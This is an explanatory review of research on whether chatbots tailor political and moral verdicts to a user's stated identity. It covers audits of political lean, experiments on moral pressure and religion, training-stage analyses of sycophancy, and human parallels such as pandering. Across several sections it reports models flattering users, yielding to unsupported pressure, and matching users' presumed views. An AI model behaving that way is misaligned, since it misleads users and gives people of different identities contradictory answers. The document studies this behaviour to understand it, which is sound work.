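Many audits report that language models lean left. Batzner and colleagues found that all six models they tested leaned towards the German left and Greens. Timoneda cites work by Sakhawat and colleagues (2026) in which 25 of 26 models fell in the left-libertarian quarter of the Political Compass. Brookings' *Is the politicization of generative AI inevitable* reports the results of political quizzes given to seven chatbots and describes chatbots as historically skewing liberal. It singles out Grok as an exception to one of its findings.

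These results are consistent enough to conclude that most models give left-leaning answers to questionnaires when given no information about the user. They don't show that a conservative who mentions their politics will receive left-leaning answers, and in Törnberg and Schimmel's experiment such a user mostly received answers closer to those of Republicans. The format also affects the results. Timoneda cites Barmettler (2026), who found that questionnaires place most models on the left, but that the models take moderate positions when they vote on the questions from 48 Swiss referendums. In the Pew comparison, "closer to Democrats" means closer to how Democrats answered between 2017 and 2021.

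A left-leaning score is also a poor guide to what a developer should change. If the developer in the earlier illustration reduced the baseline from 73.5% to 58.75%, halfway between the answers to progressives and conservatives, a standard audit would find a much weaker lean, and the two cues would produce equal shifts of 30.25 points. But if nothing else changed, progressives would still get 89% and conservatives 28.5%, so the change would not affect users who state their politics.

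## Do moral verdicts change with a user's religion or ethics?

Suppose a Catholic and a secular utilitarian, who judges actions by their effects on everyone's well-being, both ask a chatbot about assisted dying and get different answers. Whether it has tailored its opinion depends on what they were asking. A request like this could mean any of three things:

- *What does a tradition teach?* The user wants a description of Catholic or utilitarian thought.
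- *What follows for someone who accepts it?* The user wants to know what their own commitments require.
- *What is right, all things considered?* The user wants an overall judgement that doesn't take any tradition for granted.

The table shows what a consistent chatbot could reply to each request.

| Request | Catholic | Secular utilitarian | No stated identity |
|---|---|---|---|
| What does the Catholic Church teach about assisted dying? | The Church rejects it, even when the motive is compassion, and supports palliative care | Same answer | Same answer |
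| What do my own beliefs imply? | Refuse it and seek palliative care | Compare the likely outcomes, including the suffering it would prevent and any pressure on vulnerable patients | It depends on what the user believes, so the chatbot has to ask or cover several possibilities |
| Is it right, all things considered? | One answer for everyone | Same answer | Same answer |

Only a difference in the last row is clearly a change of verdict. A chatbot could give both users the same answer there, whether that is yes, no or an overview that takes no side. But if it tells the Catholic that assisted dying is wrong overall and the utilitarian that it is permissible overall, it has given opposite verdicts on the same question.

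A user's religion can sometimes matter even to an overall judgement. A Catholic who consents to a parent's assisted death might feel guilty for years, and a utilitarian would count that guilt as a cost. The same moral standard could therefore produce different advice for two people about what each should do. This is much less of a problem when the question is about a stranger's death or about the law, so such questions make a cleaner test. (A later section takes up when adapting to a user is legitimate in general.)

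People rarely make clear which of the three things they want. "I'm a Catholic. Should I agree to this?" could be a request for an answer within Catholicism or for an overall judgement. An experiment that doesn't separate the two can't show which one changed.

### Giving the model an identity

*Moral Mimicry* (Simmons, 2022) is an early experiment on political identity and moral argument, not a test of tailoring. Its prompts described a situation, named a political identity such as "liberal" or "conservative", and stated whether the action was moral or immoral. Models from the GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and OPT families then wrote a justification of about 50 words. Simmons counted words associated with five kinds of moral concern. According to Moral Foundations Theory, American liberals appeal mainly to care and fairness, while conservatives also appeal to loyalty, authority and sanctity.

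The justifications mostly followed this pattern. Simmons made 60 comparisons between liberal and conservative prompts, covering five kinds of concern, four models and three word lists. Only 11 comparisons went against the prediction, all by less than one point.

In Simmons's experiment, the verdicts could not change because the prompt fixed them, and the identity was assigned to the model, not the user. The project's web page, *moral mimicry*, describes prompting a model to simulate a liberal. *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* (2026) misreads Simmons as showing that models adapt their justifications to the "prompter's perceived identity". The experiment does show that these models could produce the moral vocabulary associated with each political side, an ability a model would need to tailor its justifications.

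*Synthetic Socratic Debates* (2025) has the same limitation. GPT-4o blamed the narrators of moral dilemmas more when it played a 60-year-old, but this doesn't show how it would answer a 60-year-old user.

### Opinions, pressure and wording

Three experiments from 2026 tested how easily outside influence changes a model's moral judgements. None of them varied the user's religion or ethical theory.

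In *Beyond Sycophancy*, Wang and Koch (2026) varied opinions and group pressure. They asked eight models to place themselves on a seven-point scale for 78 moral dilemmas, then presented an argument for a different position. The models moved 30–50% of the way to that position when it was at most two points away, but only 7–24% of the way when it was at least four points away. The drop was statistically significant in five of the eight models.

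They also inserted a position the model had not favoured and presented it as an earlier answer from the model itself, the user or another AI. GPT-4o switched to that position 91% of the time when the answer was supposedly its own, 44% when it was the user's and 17% when it was another AI's. The differences were much smaller in newer models. To test group pressure, Wang and Koch had three copies of the same model argue for assigned positions. The more capable models generally kept their original view when two of the three copies disagreed with it, and some changed it only when all three did.

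Kim and Flanigan (2026), in *Right or Wrong, Models Comply*, varied pressure alone. Their prompts claimed that experts or most people favoured an answer, without giving a reason. They measured whether models followed this pressure more often when it was helpful:

compliance asymmetry = share of wrong answers corrected ÷ share of right answers abandoned

Across nine models, the average ratio was 1.58 for factual questions and 1.04 for moral ones. Kim and Flanigan conclude that models can't distinguish good moral pressure from bad. However, "right" here means matching the labels in ETHICS, a set of moral questions. Before any pressure, the models matched those labels only 50.3% of the time, about as often as if they had guessed between the two options. If a model's answers are unrelated to the labels, the answers marked right and wrong are effectively two random halves of the same set. Pressure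 should then change both about equally often, so we would expect a ratio near 1 however sensibly the models respond to it.

Strongly worded pressure that offered no argument changed about 37% of moral answers. The rate was about 14% for GPT-4o and 65% for the smaller GPT-4o-mini. Despite its name, the study's "Contextual Identity Prompting" condition instructs the model to judge independently and includes no information about who the user is.

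In *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models*, van Nuenen and Sachdeva (2026) mainly varied the wording of 2,939 disputes from the Reddit forum where people ask whether they were in the wrong. Four models assigned blame in the original and edited versions.

| Edit | Verdicts that changed |
|---|---|
| Small changes, such as a different trivial detail | 7.5% |
| Retelling the story from another point of view or in a different style | 24.3% |
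| Adding a persuasive line, such as a claim that friends agree with the narrator | 10.8% |

The models gave inconsistent verdicts in 4–13% of cases when they judged an unchanged story repeatedly, so chance could explain the effect of the small changes.

Some of the persuasive lines expressed the narrator's opinion, and these did not always persuade the models. The line "I don't think I did anything wrong here" made the models 1.9 percentage points more likely to blame the narrator. In one story, a man had questioned his anxious girlfriend's decision to drink caffeinated tea. Three of the four models switched from blaming nobody to blaming him when this line replaced his question about whether he was wrong.

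The models may be this strict only when the prompt asks them to judge. In a smaller sample, van Nuenen and Sachdeva removed the instructions and let the models reply freely. The share of replies that blamed the narrator fell from 38.2% to 9.2%, partly because many replies gave no verdict. People who ask a chatbot for advice don't usually request a verdict in a fixed format, so the replies without instructions are probably closer to what they see.

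A model isn't at fault for changing its verdict when the facts of the case change. *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment* (Sauter and Schirmer, 2026) altered the facts of dilemmas, for example by replacing unknown hostages with the decision-maker's family. Most of the 22 models became more likely to choose the option that broke a moral rule, typically by 5 to 15 percentage points, and human participants shifted the same way. Unlike the hostages' identity, the religion of the person asking is usually not part of the dilemma.

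### Stating a religion

Few studies have directly tested whether a user's stated religion changes a model's moral verdicts, and there seems to be no comparable test of a stated ethical theory such as utilitarianism. Perez and colleagues ran a similar test, but their questions covered philosophy in general, not just ethics. Although race is not a moral doctrine, Weeber and colleagues found that stating a user's race changed models' verdicts on Reddit disputes.

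The most direct test is *FaithfulBench*, by Kadous, Olsen and colleagues (2026). They prepared 555 personal dilemmas, each based on one of eight traditions, including a secular philosophical one. They presented each dilemma in three ways: without naming the tradition, with one line describing the user as a practising member "who wants to live by their faith", or with a guide to advising people in that tradition. After the model's first answer, the simulated user pushed for the answer they wanted. Two language models scored the advice from -1 (against the tradition) to +1 (what a wise companion from the tradition would endorse). The table shows average scores after the push.

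| Model | Tradition not named | One line | Guide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | +0.51 | +0.82 | +0.95 |
| Inkling (Thinking Machines) | +0.48 | +0.79 | +0.95 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | +0.35 | +0.69 | +0.88 |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | +0.09 | +0.54 | +0.91 |
| Qwen3-235B | -0.42 | -0.12 | +0.37 |

Adding one line about the user's faith moved every model's advice 0.30 to 0.45 points towards that faith. This is good evidence that a stated religion changes moral advice, though no human scored the answers and one of the two judges, Gemini 3.6 Flash, was also one of the models tested.

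A higher score is not good evidence that the models changed their overall verdicts. A user who wants to live by their faith has more or less asked what that faith requires, so the score may only mean that the model answered this question better. Each dilemma belonged to a single tradition, so Kadous and colleagues measured the shift from the baseline but never compared the answers a Catholic and a Muslim would get to the same question.

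In one of the Catholic dilemmas, the user has to make medical decisions for a father with terminal cancer, and both siblings favour an assisted death. When the prompt identified the user as a practising Catholic, GPT-5.6 Terra replied that the Church could not approve of intentionally causing death. The model recommended relieving the father's pain and calling a priest, and one of the judges gave the reply +1.

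The user then asked Terra to set the faith aside and give "the sensible call". Terra replied that in secular ethics the father's own choice would carry "very great weight", provided he was competent to decide and nobody was coercing him. The judge lowered the score to -1, saying Terra had contradicted its earlier guidance.

This fails the researchers' standard of faithfulness to the user's tradition, but it is weak evidence of a changed verdict because the user had changed the question. Terra attributed the prohibition to the Church and the importance of the father's choice to secular ethics, and it could have given both answers with the same overall verdict on what was right. To test whether that verdict changes, an experimenter would have to ask Terra whether the assisted death was right, all things considered, and repeat the question as a utilitarian and as a user with no stated identity.

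### The baseline is not neutral between faiths

When a prompt doesn't name the user's religion, the model's advice may still suit some religions better than others. In the dilemmas that did not name a tradition, the average score was +0.45 for Buddhism, Taoism and secular philosophy, but -0.03 for Catholicism and Sunni Islam. Some of this difference may come from the choice of dilemmas or from stricter scoring guidance for some traditions.

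Kadous and colleagues read a sample of low-scoring answers and found what they call a secular therapeutic default. These answers tended to put the user's own choice first, treat guilt as something to relieve and present religious duties as options. For example, one user planned to miss Friday congregational prayer for a regular work meeting. Inkling correctly explained that the prayer was an obligation, but then described missing it as "a strategic choice". This user had revealed a good deal about their religion without naming it, so "not named" cases can still contain evidence of the user's religion.

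Models also tend to leave religion out. *Omissive Bias in Religious Representation* (Wingate, Carty and colleagues, 2026) asked 27 models 150 questions about matters such as grief, forgiveness and marriage. Only about 8% of the answers mentioned a religion, religious practice or religious leader. The researchers chose these questions from a pool of 343 because the models' answers to them fell furthest short of what Americans expected, so the rate across the whole pool was probably higher. The scoring may also have been strict, since one answer that suggested talking to a "spiritual advisor" was counted as containing no religion.

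An answer about guilt that offers self-reflection and apology but leaves out confession and prayer does not necessarily oppose religion, though it is closer to what a secular user would expect than to what many religious users would. Wingate and colleagues leave open whether models adapt appropriately once they know that a user is religious.

Models also respond differently depending on which faith a user mentions. In *When AI Takes Sides on Questions of Faith*, Israelsen, Carty and colleagues (2026) simulated lifelong members of one group who now felt drawn to another. They tested all 182 ordered pairs of 14 groups, including atheists and agnostics, on 20 models. One of the 20, GPT-5.4, rated all the replies, including its own, from 1 (strongly discouraging) to 7 (strongly encouraging). On average, the replies were more supportive of joining the Catholic, Bahá'í and Sikh faiths than of leaving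 them, but more supportive of leaving atheism, agnosticism and the Jehovah's Witnesses than of joining them.

These users stated their current religion, so this is not strictly a baseline without identity. Reversing a pair changes the question as well as the user, so it isn't an identity-swap test either. But the models had no user profile or earlier conversation, so their unequal treatment of the groups must have come from the models themselves and the religions named in the question.

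Unequal treatment isn't always prejudice, so Israelsen and colleagues don't assume that every asymmetry is bias. For example, when a Jewish user felt drawn to the Jehovah's Witnesses, Claude Sonnet 4.6 mentioned the organisation's failed prophecies and the psychological harm that leaving it can cause, which a careful human adviser might also mention.

If a model's default moral advice is secular, "I'm a Catholic" could change the advice more than "I'm an atheist", even if the model has the same tendency to accommodate both users. A left-leaning default could have a similar effect in politics.

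### Can a chatbot change someone's moral views?

A difference in verdicts matters more if chatbots influence what people believe. Two experiments suggest that they can, but the chatbots in both had instructions to push people in a particular direction, so the experiments did not measure the effect of tailoring.

In *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (Teng, Zhong and colleagues, 2026), 53 participants rated on a nine-point scale how immoral certain acts were, such as a manager promoting a relative who performed poorly. A chatbot then argued for leniency if the rating was above 5 and for strictness if it was below 5. Average ratings fell from 7.5 to 7.0 after the arguments for leniency and rose from 3.2 to 4.4 after the arguments for strictness. Both changes were still present two weeks later.

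Extreme ratings tend to drift towards the middle when people repeat them, which would produce the same pattern. The researchers report that further analyses ruled this out. But the ratings in their control condition averaged about 5.5, so they had less room to drift and were an imperfect comparison.

Lyu, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Morally Programmed LLMs Reshape Human Morality*, provide stronger evidence because they assigned people to chatbots at random. One chatbot reasoned from moral rules (deontology) and the other from consequences (utilitarianism). The 124 participants judged 20 dilemmas about harmful acts. In half, the harm led to a better overall outcome, so the two theories disagreed. In the rest it didn't, so both theories rejected the act. The usual formulas for separating the two tendencies are:

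utilitarian score U = share of acts rejected when the theories agree − share rejected when they disagree

deontological score = share rejected when the theories disagree ÷ (1 − U)

Someone who rejects 90% of the acts when the theories agree and 50% when they disagree has a utilitarian score of 0.4 and a deontological score of 0.5 ÷ 0.6, or about 0.83.

Participants moved towards their chatbot's moral theory. Immediately afterwards, the two groups differed by 0.90 standard deviations in their deontological scores and 0.98 in their utilitarian scores. Two weeks later, the differences were still 0.53 and 0.73. The dilemmas were the same each time, so some participants may have remembered their earlier answers.

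Lyu and colleagues then asked 274 Americans about 11 policies after a similar exercise, including the legalisation of euthanasia and physician-assisted dying. The rule-based chatbot raised people's deontological scores, and people with higher scores were less willing to support legalisation. The utilitarian chatbot raised utilitarian scores, but this had no significant effect on support for any of the policies. These policy effects are less certain than the changes in moral scores, because the researchers inferred them from the association between scores and policy views.

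## Why do models tailor, and do users reward it?

Tailoring could have several causes, which can act together. A model trained to predict text learns which views tend to go with an author's identity. Preference training can reward agreement if raters like it. The company running a chatbot can also give the model a profile of the user and instruct it to personalise its answers. These causes need different remedies. A company can delete a profile quickly, but removing an association learned from text would take more training.

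### Predicting the author's next sentence

In human-written text, "I am a conservative Republican" probably comes before opposition to higher taxes more often than before support for them. A model that has learned this pattern can produce a conservative answer even if nobody has rewarded it for pleasing a reader. Fu and colleagues explain the response to identity labels this way. The model predicts a group's position from correlations in its training data, and the prediction can be right about the group's average but wrong about the individual.

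This pattern concerns what the same author writes next, but a chatbot's reply is supposed to come from someone else. A model trained only to predict text may not distinguish between the two. For example, the test items written by Perez and colleagues contain a biography, a question, two options and the word "Answer:". The most likely continuation may be the answer that the person in the biography would give, in which case the model is completing that person's questionnaire rather than agreeing with them.

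### What raters prefer

Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, examined whether human ratings reward agreement. They took 15,000 pairs of responses from a dataset that Anthropic had used in training, in which people had marked the response they preferred. GPT-4 then compared the responses in each pair on 23 features, such as which was better written, which was more assertive and which agreed better with the user's beliefs. Each feature φ scored +1 if response A had more of it, -1 if response B did, and 0 if they were similar. Finally, the researchers estimated a weight α for each feature, choosing weights that best predicted people's choices:

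probability that people prefer A = σ(α₁φ₁ + α₂φ₂ + … + α₂₃φ₂₃), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ)

If the features cancel out, the sum is 0 and the probability is 50%. A single feature with a weight of 0.24 would raise it to 56%, which is about the largest effect the researchers found for any feature. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the most predictive features, though not always the top one. Truthfulness also made a response more likely to win. Together, the 23 features predicted 71.3% of choices in pairs they had held back, about as well as a large preference model trained on the same data.

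An advantage of a few percentage points may sound harmless, but training can enlarge it. In the standard form of preference training, the model earns a reward for preferred responses and pays a penalty, with strength β, for departing from its earlier behaviour. If agreement earns a fixed bonus and all else is equal, the best possible result is:

new log odds of agreeing = old log odds + bonus ÷ β

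With a reward bonus of 0.24 for agreement and a β of 0.1, a model that agreed half the time would end up agreeing 92% of the time. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) formally describes how biased comparisons produce a biased reward, and how training on that reward makes the model agree more often. Real training is messier because it rewards many features at once and stops before reaching the optimum.

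Sharma and colleagues generated up to 32 responses to each prompt and kept the one that scored highest with the preference model used for Claude 2. This reduced two of the three kinds of sycophancy they measured. However, some kinds increased during Claude 2's reinforcement learning, the stage that trains a model to earn higher scores. Sycophancy was already present when that stage began, so the researchers concluded that earlier training probably contributed too.

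Sharma and colleagues' analysis doesn't establish that raters reward a response for matching a user's identity. GPT-4 scored agreement with the user's stated beliefs and agreement with their implied beliefs as separate features, but the two overlapped too much for reliable separate estimates. The researchers therefore reported only the combined effect, which could come mostly from stated beliefs. An implied belief is also more informative than an identity. Asking how to fight a tax increase, for example, implies a view on it in a way that mentioning being 70 does not. A direct test would have raters compare two responses to a user who gives only a political label, one that matches the group's usual view and one that doesn't.

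### Testing a model after each stage

Researchers can separate the effects of different training stages by testing the same model before and after each one. If a model already tailors its answers before preference training, the ratings used in that stage can't be the original cause. Yang and colleagues ran these tests on three small open models, using the political questions from Perez and colleagues. The table gives the percentage of answers that agreed with the user described in the biography. A model that ignored the biography should score about 50%.

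| After this stage | SmolLM3 3B | OLMo 3 7B | Tülu 3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text prediction | 69.8 | 62.8 | 66.6 |
| Extra training on reasoning | 96.8 | – | – |
| Instruction tuning | 92.3 | 70.1 | 86.9 |
| Preference training | 91.0 | 75.2 | 90.8 |
| Final model | 90.8 | 93.0 | 93.1 |

All three models matched the user more often than chance after learning only to predict text. Preference training then changed the scores by just -1.3, +5.1 and +3.9 points. The largest increase came at a different stage in each model. In OLMo 3 it came in the final stage, reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, which are given for answers that can be checked, such as solutions to maths problems. It isn't clear why such rewards would make a model match its users' politics.

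Yang and colleagues summarise their results by dividing a model's score after instruction tuning by its final score, which makes the early stages look more important than they were. OLMo 3 gets 75% on the political questions, but it would have got 54% even if it had ignored the biography at that stage. If we count only the part of each score above 50%, then after instruction tuning OLMo 3 had 47% of its final tendency to match the user, compared with 86% for Tülu 3 and slightly over 100% for SmolLM3. Most of the matching in Tülu 3 and SmolLM3 therefore came before preference training. OLMo 3 is an exception, but preference training still explains little of its increase.

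These results don't entirely rule out human preferences as a cause of tailoring. Models that had already gone through preference training wrote many of the instruction-tuning examples, so raters' preferences could have influenced the models trained on them. The biographies state views as well as identities, so the table can't show when in training models start responding to identity alone.

Blank, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*, reached a different conclusion about the same OLMo 3 model. On their measure, its rate of sycophantic agreement more than doubled during preference training and stayed high afterwards. They traced this to the models that wrote the training responses. The more sycophantic the model that wrote the preferred responses was, compared with the one that wrote the rejected responses,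 the more sycophantic the trained model became. This can happen even when the examples themselves are neutral, so preference training can spread sycophancy without any rater having chosen agreement over disagreement.

Part of the conflict may arise because "sycophancy" covers two behaviours. Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, tested 13 versions of models from five families on factual multiple-choice questions. When a claim came before the question, even models trained only to predict text moved towards it, and they moved further if the claim came from a professor than if it came from a stranger who is usually wrong. When the user objected after the model had answered, these models mostly kept their answers, but every version with further training gave way more often than the text-prediction model it started from. A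 user's political biography resembles the claim before the question, and repeated arguing resembles the objection, so a long political conversation could involve both behaviours.

Yao and colleagues also showed why counting changed answers can mislead. They measured a model's lead, the log odds of its own answer over the suggested one, with and without the claim:

push = lead without the claim − lead with the claim

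The model switches to the suggested answer only if the push from the user's claim is at least as large as the original answer's lead. A push of 2 overturns a lead of 1 but not a lead of 5. Later training made these leads much larger, so the models could switch less often even if the user's claim pushed them just as much.

In one of their controls, the sentence "One of the listed options is B", which endorses nothing, shifted answers toward B at least half as much as a professor's endorsement did. Some of what looks like deference to an opinion is therefore a response to seeing an option named. This effect can't explain why models respond to identity labels, because those labels don't name an option.

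### Why one cause is not enough

In the experiment by Fu and colleagues, the models that responded most to users' identities tended to respond least to their stated opinions. This suggests that preference training doesn't simply give models a general tendency to please, stronger in some than in others, because the models with the strongest tendency should then respond strongly to both.

Separate causes better explain why models respond to users' identities and to their stated opinions. To respond to an identity, a model must associate a group with certain views, which it can learn from predicting text, whereas responding to a stated opinion only requires giving weight to what the user has said. Training a model to resist users' opinions might therefore leave its associations with identities unchanged. This explanation is speculative, because the 13 models came from different developers and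 nobody has traced both responses through the training of one model.

Product design can also cause tailoring. Personalised products give the model a user profile, much as Fu and colleagues did, and the model may treat that profile as an instruction to adapt its answer. To isolate this cause, researchers could give one model the same profile and question twice, once with an instruction to personalise and once with an instruction to ignore the profile. Comparing training stages would not reveal it, because the company adds the profile after training.

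### Do users want slanted answers?

Evidence that training data rewards agreement doesn't show that people want a chatbot to share their politics. Sean Westwood, Justin Grimmer and Andrew Hall (2025) put 30 contested political questions, such as whether the United States should abolish the death penalty, to 24 models from eight companies. They then showed Americans pairs of anonymised answers and asked them directly about the answers' slant. Polarization Research Lab's *Model Slant dashboard shows how American partisans view LLMs* (2025) reports a total of 180,126 evaluations from 10,007 people.

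According to Harrison (2025), in *Popular AI Models Show Partisan Bias When Asked to Talk Politics*, Republicans perceived a left-leaning slant in the models of all eight companies, and Democrats perceived one in the models of seven. In *AI's Political Architecture*, an essay on the research, Hall reports that Republicans rated the quality of Republican-slanted answers more highly than other people did, and Democrats did the same for Democratic-slanted answers. But Republicans, Democrats and independents all gave much higher ratings to answers that the evaluators had scored as unslanted.

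This is good evidence against the idea that people simply want a chatbot to repeat their side's position. However, the people who rated the answers also decided what counted as slanted. Republicans saw more left-wing slant than Democrats did in the same models, so perceived slant depends partly on the reader. Someone who agrees with an answer may well consider it both balanced and good, so some of the apparent preference for neutrality could be a preference for agreement.

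The researchers also instructed models to be neutral, which is a better test because it changed the answers themselves. The new answers used more words such as "balance" and "complex". Harrison reports that users found them less biased and of higher quality, and were more inclined to trust them. But the usual answers leaned left, so making them neutral also moved them closer to Republicans' views. Republicans may therefore have approved because the answers were neutral or because they were closer to their own views. Approval from Democrats would be better evidence that users value neutrality, since the neutral answers were further from Democrats' views.

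The experiment measured reactions to slant rather than tailoring, because nobody received an answer adapted to their own profile. People also compared answers side by side, which probably makes a slant easier to notice than in an ordinary chat.

Even if people like neutral answers best, their ratings can teach a model to tailor. Suppose a conservative ranks a neutral answer first, a conservative one second and a liberal one third. If the rater is shown only the conservative and liberal answers, the conservative one wins, and training rewards the model for matching the rater. The neutral answer can win only if the model produces it and the developer includes it in the comparison. So the preferences that Westwood, Grimmer and Hall found are compatible with the reward for agreement that Sharma and colleagues found.

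### Considered judgements and momentary ratings

In *Don't Let AI Choose Your Politics For You*, Hall suggests another way to reconcile the findings. People may want neutrality when they think about it but enjoy agreement while using a chatbot. Hall notes that other research suggests users prefer chatbots that share their politics, even though these chatbots leave them less informed.

If Hall is right, a thumbs-up given immediately after an answer would reflect the user's momentary preference, and a developer who trained on such ratings would get more tailoring than users would choose on reflection. OpenAI had a related problem in April 2025, when an update made GPT-4o unusually agreeable. The company withdrew the update within days and, as Hall recounts, said it would rely less on short-term feedback. OpenAI evidently considered such feedback a risk, but the complaints were about general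 flattery, not politics.

The evidence for a conflict in politics is still indirect, because Westwood, Grimmer and Hall collected the considered judgements, while the evidence about personalised chatbots comes from other studies. Differences between the participants or the answers could explain the contrast. A better test would have the same people rate political answers during their own conversations, then rate them again after seeing what the chatbot told someone with opposing politics. If they approved at first and objected later, both ratings would be sincere, and a developer would have to decide which to train on.

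## How do people tailor what they say to an audience?

People also adjust to their listeners, sometimes only in how they speak and sometimes in what they claim. *Language Style as Audience Design* (1984), by the linguist Allan Bell, draws on his recordings of New Zealand newsreaders who worked for two radio stations in the same studios. The same newsreader pronounced the "t" in words like "better" almost as a "d" more often on the station with the less prestigious audience. Bell argued that speakers design their style mainly for the person they are addressing, and less for anyone else listening.

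Survey interviews show that the substance of an answer can change too. Howard Schuman and Jean Converse (1971) compared how Black residents of Detroit answered Black and white interviewers. Respondents expressed less hostility towards white people and less support for militant protest when the interviewer was white, but their answers about their background and living conditions hardly differed. The interviewers stated no opinion, so respondents apparently guessed from race what would be welcome or safe to say. This is perhaps the closest human equivalent of a model responding to an identity label. It also has the same baseline problem, because respondents may have softened their views for white interviewers, hardened them for Black ones, or both.

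### Saying is believing

A speaker who tailors a message may come to believe it. *Audience-Tuning Effects on Memory* (Echterhoff, Higgins and Groll, 2005) describes the classic demonstration by Higgins and Rholes (1978). Participants read a short essay about a person whose behaviour could be seen kindly or unkindly, for example as adventurous or reckless. They then described the person, without naming them, to a listener who had to work out who it was.

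Participants wrote more favourable descriptions of a person if they had heard that the listener liked that person, and less favourable ones if they had heard that the listener disliked them. When participants later tried to recall the original essay about the person, their memories were skewed in the same direction as their descriptions, even after two weeks. Psychologists call this the "saying-is-believing" effect.

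The effect disappeared when participants knew the listener's attitude and expected to write a description but never did, so knowing the attitude was not enough to produce it. Older research on political topics had suggested that it was enough. Manis, Cornell and Moore (1974) describe a study in which people read arguments for and against lowering the voting age, expecting to use them in a speech. A week later, they remembered more of the arguments that suited the expected audience. But these people may have started composing the speech in their heads, which would make the two results easier to reconcile.

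Echterhoff and colleagues tested whether the effect also depends on a "shared reality", the sense that another person sees the matter the same way. In their first experiment, 65 students at the University of Cologne described a man called Michael to a listener called Armin. Ten minutes later, the experimenter told them either that Armin had recognised Michael from the description or that he had not. The students then wrote down what they remembered of the essay. Two coders rated the texts from -5 (extremely negative) to +5 (extremely positive).

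| Text | Armin likes Michael | Armin dislikes Michael |
|---|---|---|
| Description for Armin | +1.00 | -0.86 |
| Recall after Armin recognised Michael | +0.84 | -0.63 |
| Recall after Armin failed to recognise Michael | +0.16 | 0.00 |

The students' memories differed by about 1.2 standard deviations after success and hardly at all after failure. The students had finished their descriptions before they heard the result, so writing a slanted description can't be enough on its own to produce the difference in memory.

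Alternatively, students may simply have taken the failure as a sign that their description was wrong. A second experiment avoided this problem by varying whether the listener belonged to the speaker's own group. Speakers tuned their descriptions to both kinds of listener, but their memories shifted only after they addressed a member of their own group. Their trust in the listener's judgement of people partly explained the difference. A person can therefore tell an audience what it wants to hear without coming to believe it.

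Pinelli and colleagues (2022) found that when speakers addressed several audiences, their memories leaned only towards the audience that had supposedly recognised the person they described. *You Are the One I Want to Communicate With!* found that only participants with a desirable listener adapted their descriptions.

Several groups have replicated the basic effect since the 1980s. *The Influence of Communication Modality on the "Saying-Is-Believing" Effect* (Yin and Liu, 2025) reproduced it in China, and found that the bias was larger online with a disapproving audience and larger offline with an approving one. Yin and Liu also point out that most studies use nearly the same set-up, a written description for an invented listener, so there is less evidence from real conversation than the number of replications suggests. The theory also requires the speaker to be uncertain, so someone with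 firm views on abortion would probably be harder to shift than a student who has just read about Michael.

### When pandering pays

A politician panders by choosing what voters want over what the politician believes is right. In *The Politician and the Judge*, Maskin and Tirole (2004) model when this is worthwhile. An official makes one decision, stands for re-election, and makes a second decision if re-elected. Each decision is between a popular policy, which voters think is probably best, and an unpopular one. The official knows which policy is best, but voters don't find out before the election.

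The official gains G from choosing the policy they prefer and R from a term in office. A factor β scales down future gains. Voters re-elect the official only after the popular choice. An official who prefers the unpopular policy can therefore follow their own judgement and gain G now, or pander and gain β(G + R) later. The R from the current term is the same either way, so it drops out. Pandering pays if:

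β(G + R) > G

Suppose G is 10 and β is 0.8. If office is worth 2, pandering yields 0.8 × 12 = 9.6, which is less than G, so the official follows their own judgement. If office is worth 5, pandering yields 12 and the official chooses the popular policy. But if the present decision is unusually important, such as whether to go to war, and choosing well is worth 20, the official would again follow their own judgement and give up office.

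The model also shows how pandering harms voters. Suppose the popular policy is best 60% of the time and 70% of officials share the voters' interests. An unelected official who follows their own preferences would get 1.4 of the two decisions right on average. An elected official who panders would get 1.3, because their first decision would follow the voters' guess. An elected official who doesn't pander would get 1.44, because voters could replace some of the officials who don't share their interests. Elections help in this example only if officials' wish to stay in office is too weak to make them pander.

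Pandering also hides what officials are like, because they all make the same choice before the election. (A later section describes an economic model that applies related reasoning to political advice from AI.) Pandering changes what officials try to learn, too. In a version of Maskin and Tirole's model where information is costly, a politician who intends to pander has a reason to pay for opinion polls but not for research into which policy works.

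Brandice Canes-Wrone, Michael Herron and Kenneth Shotts (2001) developed an earlier model in which voters may learn the result of a policy before the election. Maskin and Tirole note that the official in that model wants to look competent rather than to show that they share the voters' interests. Stanford Graduate School of Business (2011) quotes the key idea, an "asymmetric burden of proof". Voters keep an official who made the popular choice unless they learn it was wrong, but keep one who made the unpopular choice only if they learn it was right.

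Suppose an official believes there is a 70% chance that the unpopular policy is right. If voters have a 20% chance of learning the result, the probability that they discover the popular policy was wrong is 0.2 × 0.7 = 0.14. The table shows the official's chance of re-election.

| Chance that voters learn the result | After the popular choice | After the unpopular choice |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 86% | 14% |
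| 90% | 37% | 63% |

In this illustration, an official who wants to be re-elected is safer choosing the popular policy until the chance of discovery passes about 71%. Above that, the safer choice is the policy the official thinks is right.

Some evidence fits these models. Maskin and Tirole cite a finding that employees file more discrimination cases in American states where judges face re-election, which the original researchers attribute to the judges' incentives. A press release on Newswise reports that Canes-Wrone and Shotts found presidents most willing to take unpopular positions when their approval was well above or well below average. This would make sense if a president who is almost certain to win or lose has little to gain from pandering.

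### What voters punish

In these models, a politician makes one public choice that every voter can see. Opinion tailoring is more like a campaign that sends different messages to different groups. Hersh and Schaffner (2011), in *When Pandering is Not Persuasive*, tested such messages on 2,500 Americans. Each person read about a fictional candidate for Congress, who was a Democrat in half the cases and a Republican in the rest. The candidate promised to work hard for the middle class, Latinos, unions or religious conservatives. People then rated from 0 to 100 how likely they would be to vote for the candidate. The researchers left out the people who answered "not sure", about a third of the total.

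People outside a targeted group rated Williams an estimated 18 to 36 points lower when he appealed to that group than when he promised to work for the middle class. Members of the group usually did not rate him clearly higher. The exception was a Republican appeal to religious conservatives, which raised support among born-again Christians by more than 20 points. The result for Latinos is much less certain, because only about 16 Hispanic respondents would have rated each version of the candidate.

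These estimates also show how accurate targeting has to be. The Republican appeal to religious conservatives gained about 23 points among born-again Christians and lost about 30 among everyone else. If m is the share of recipients who are born-again Christians, the appeal beats the middle-class promise only when:

23m > 30(1 − m)

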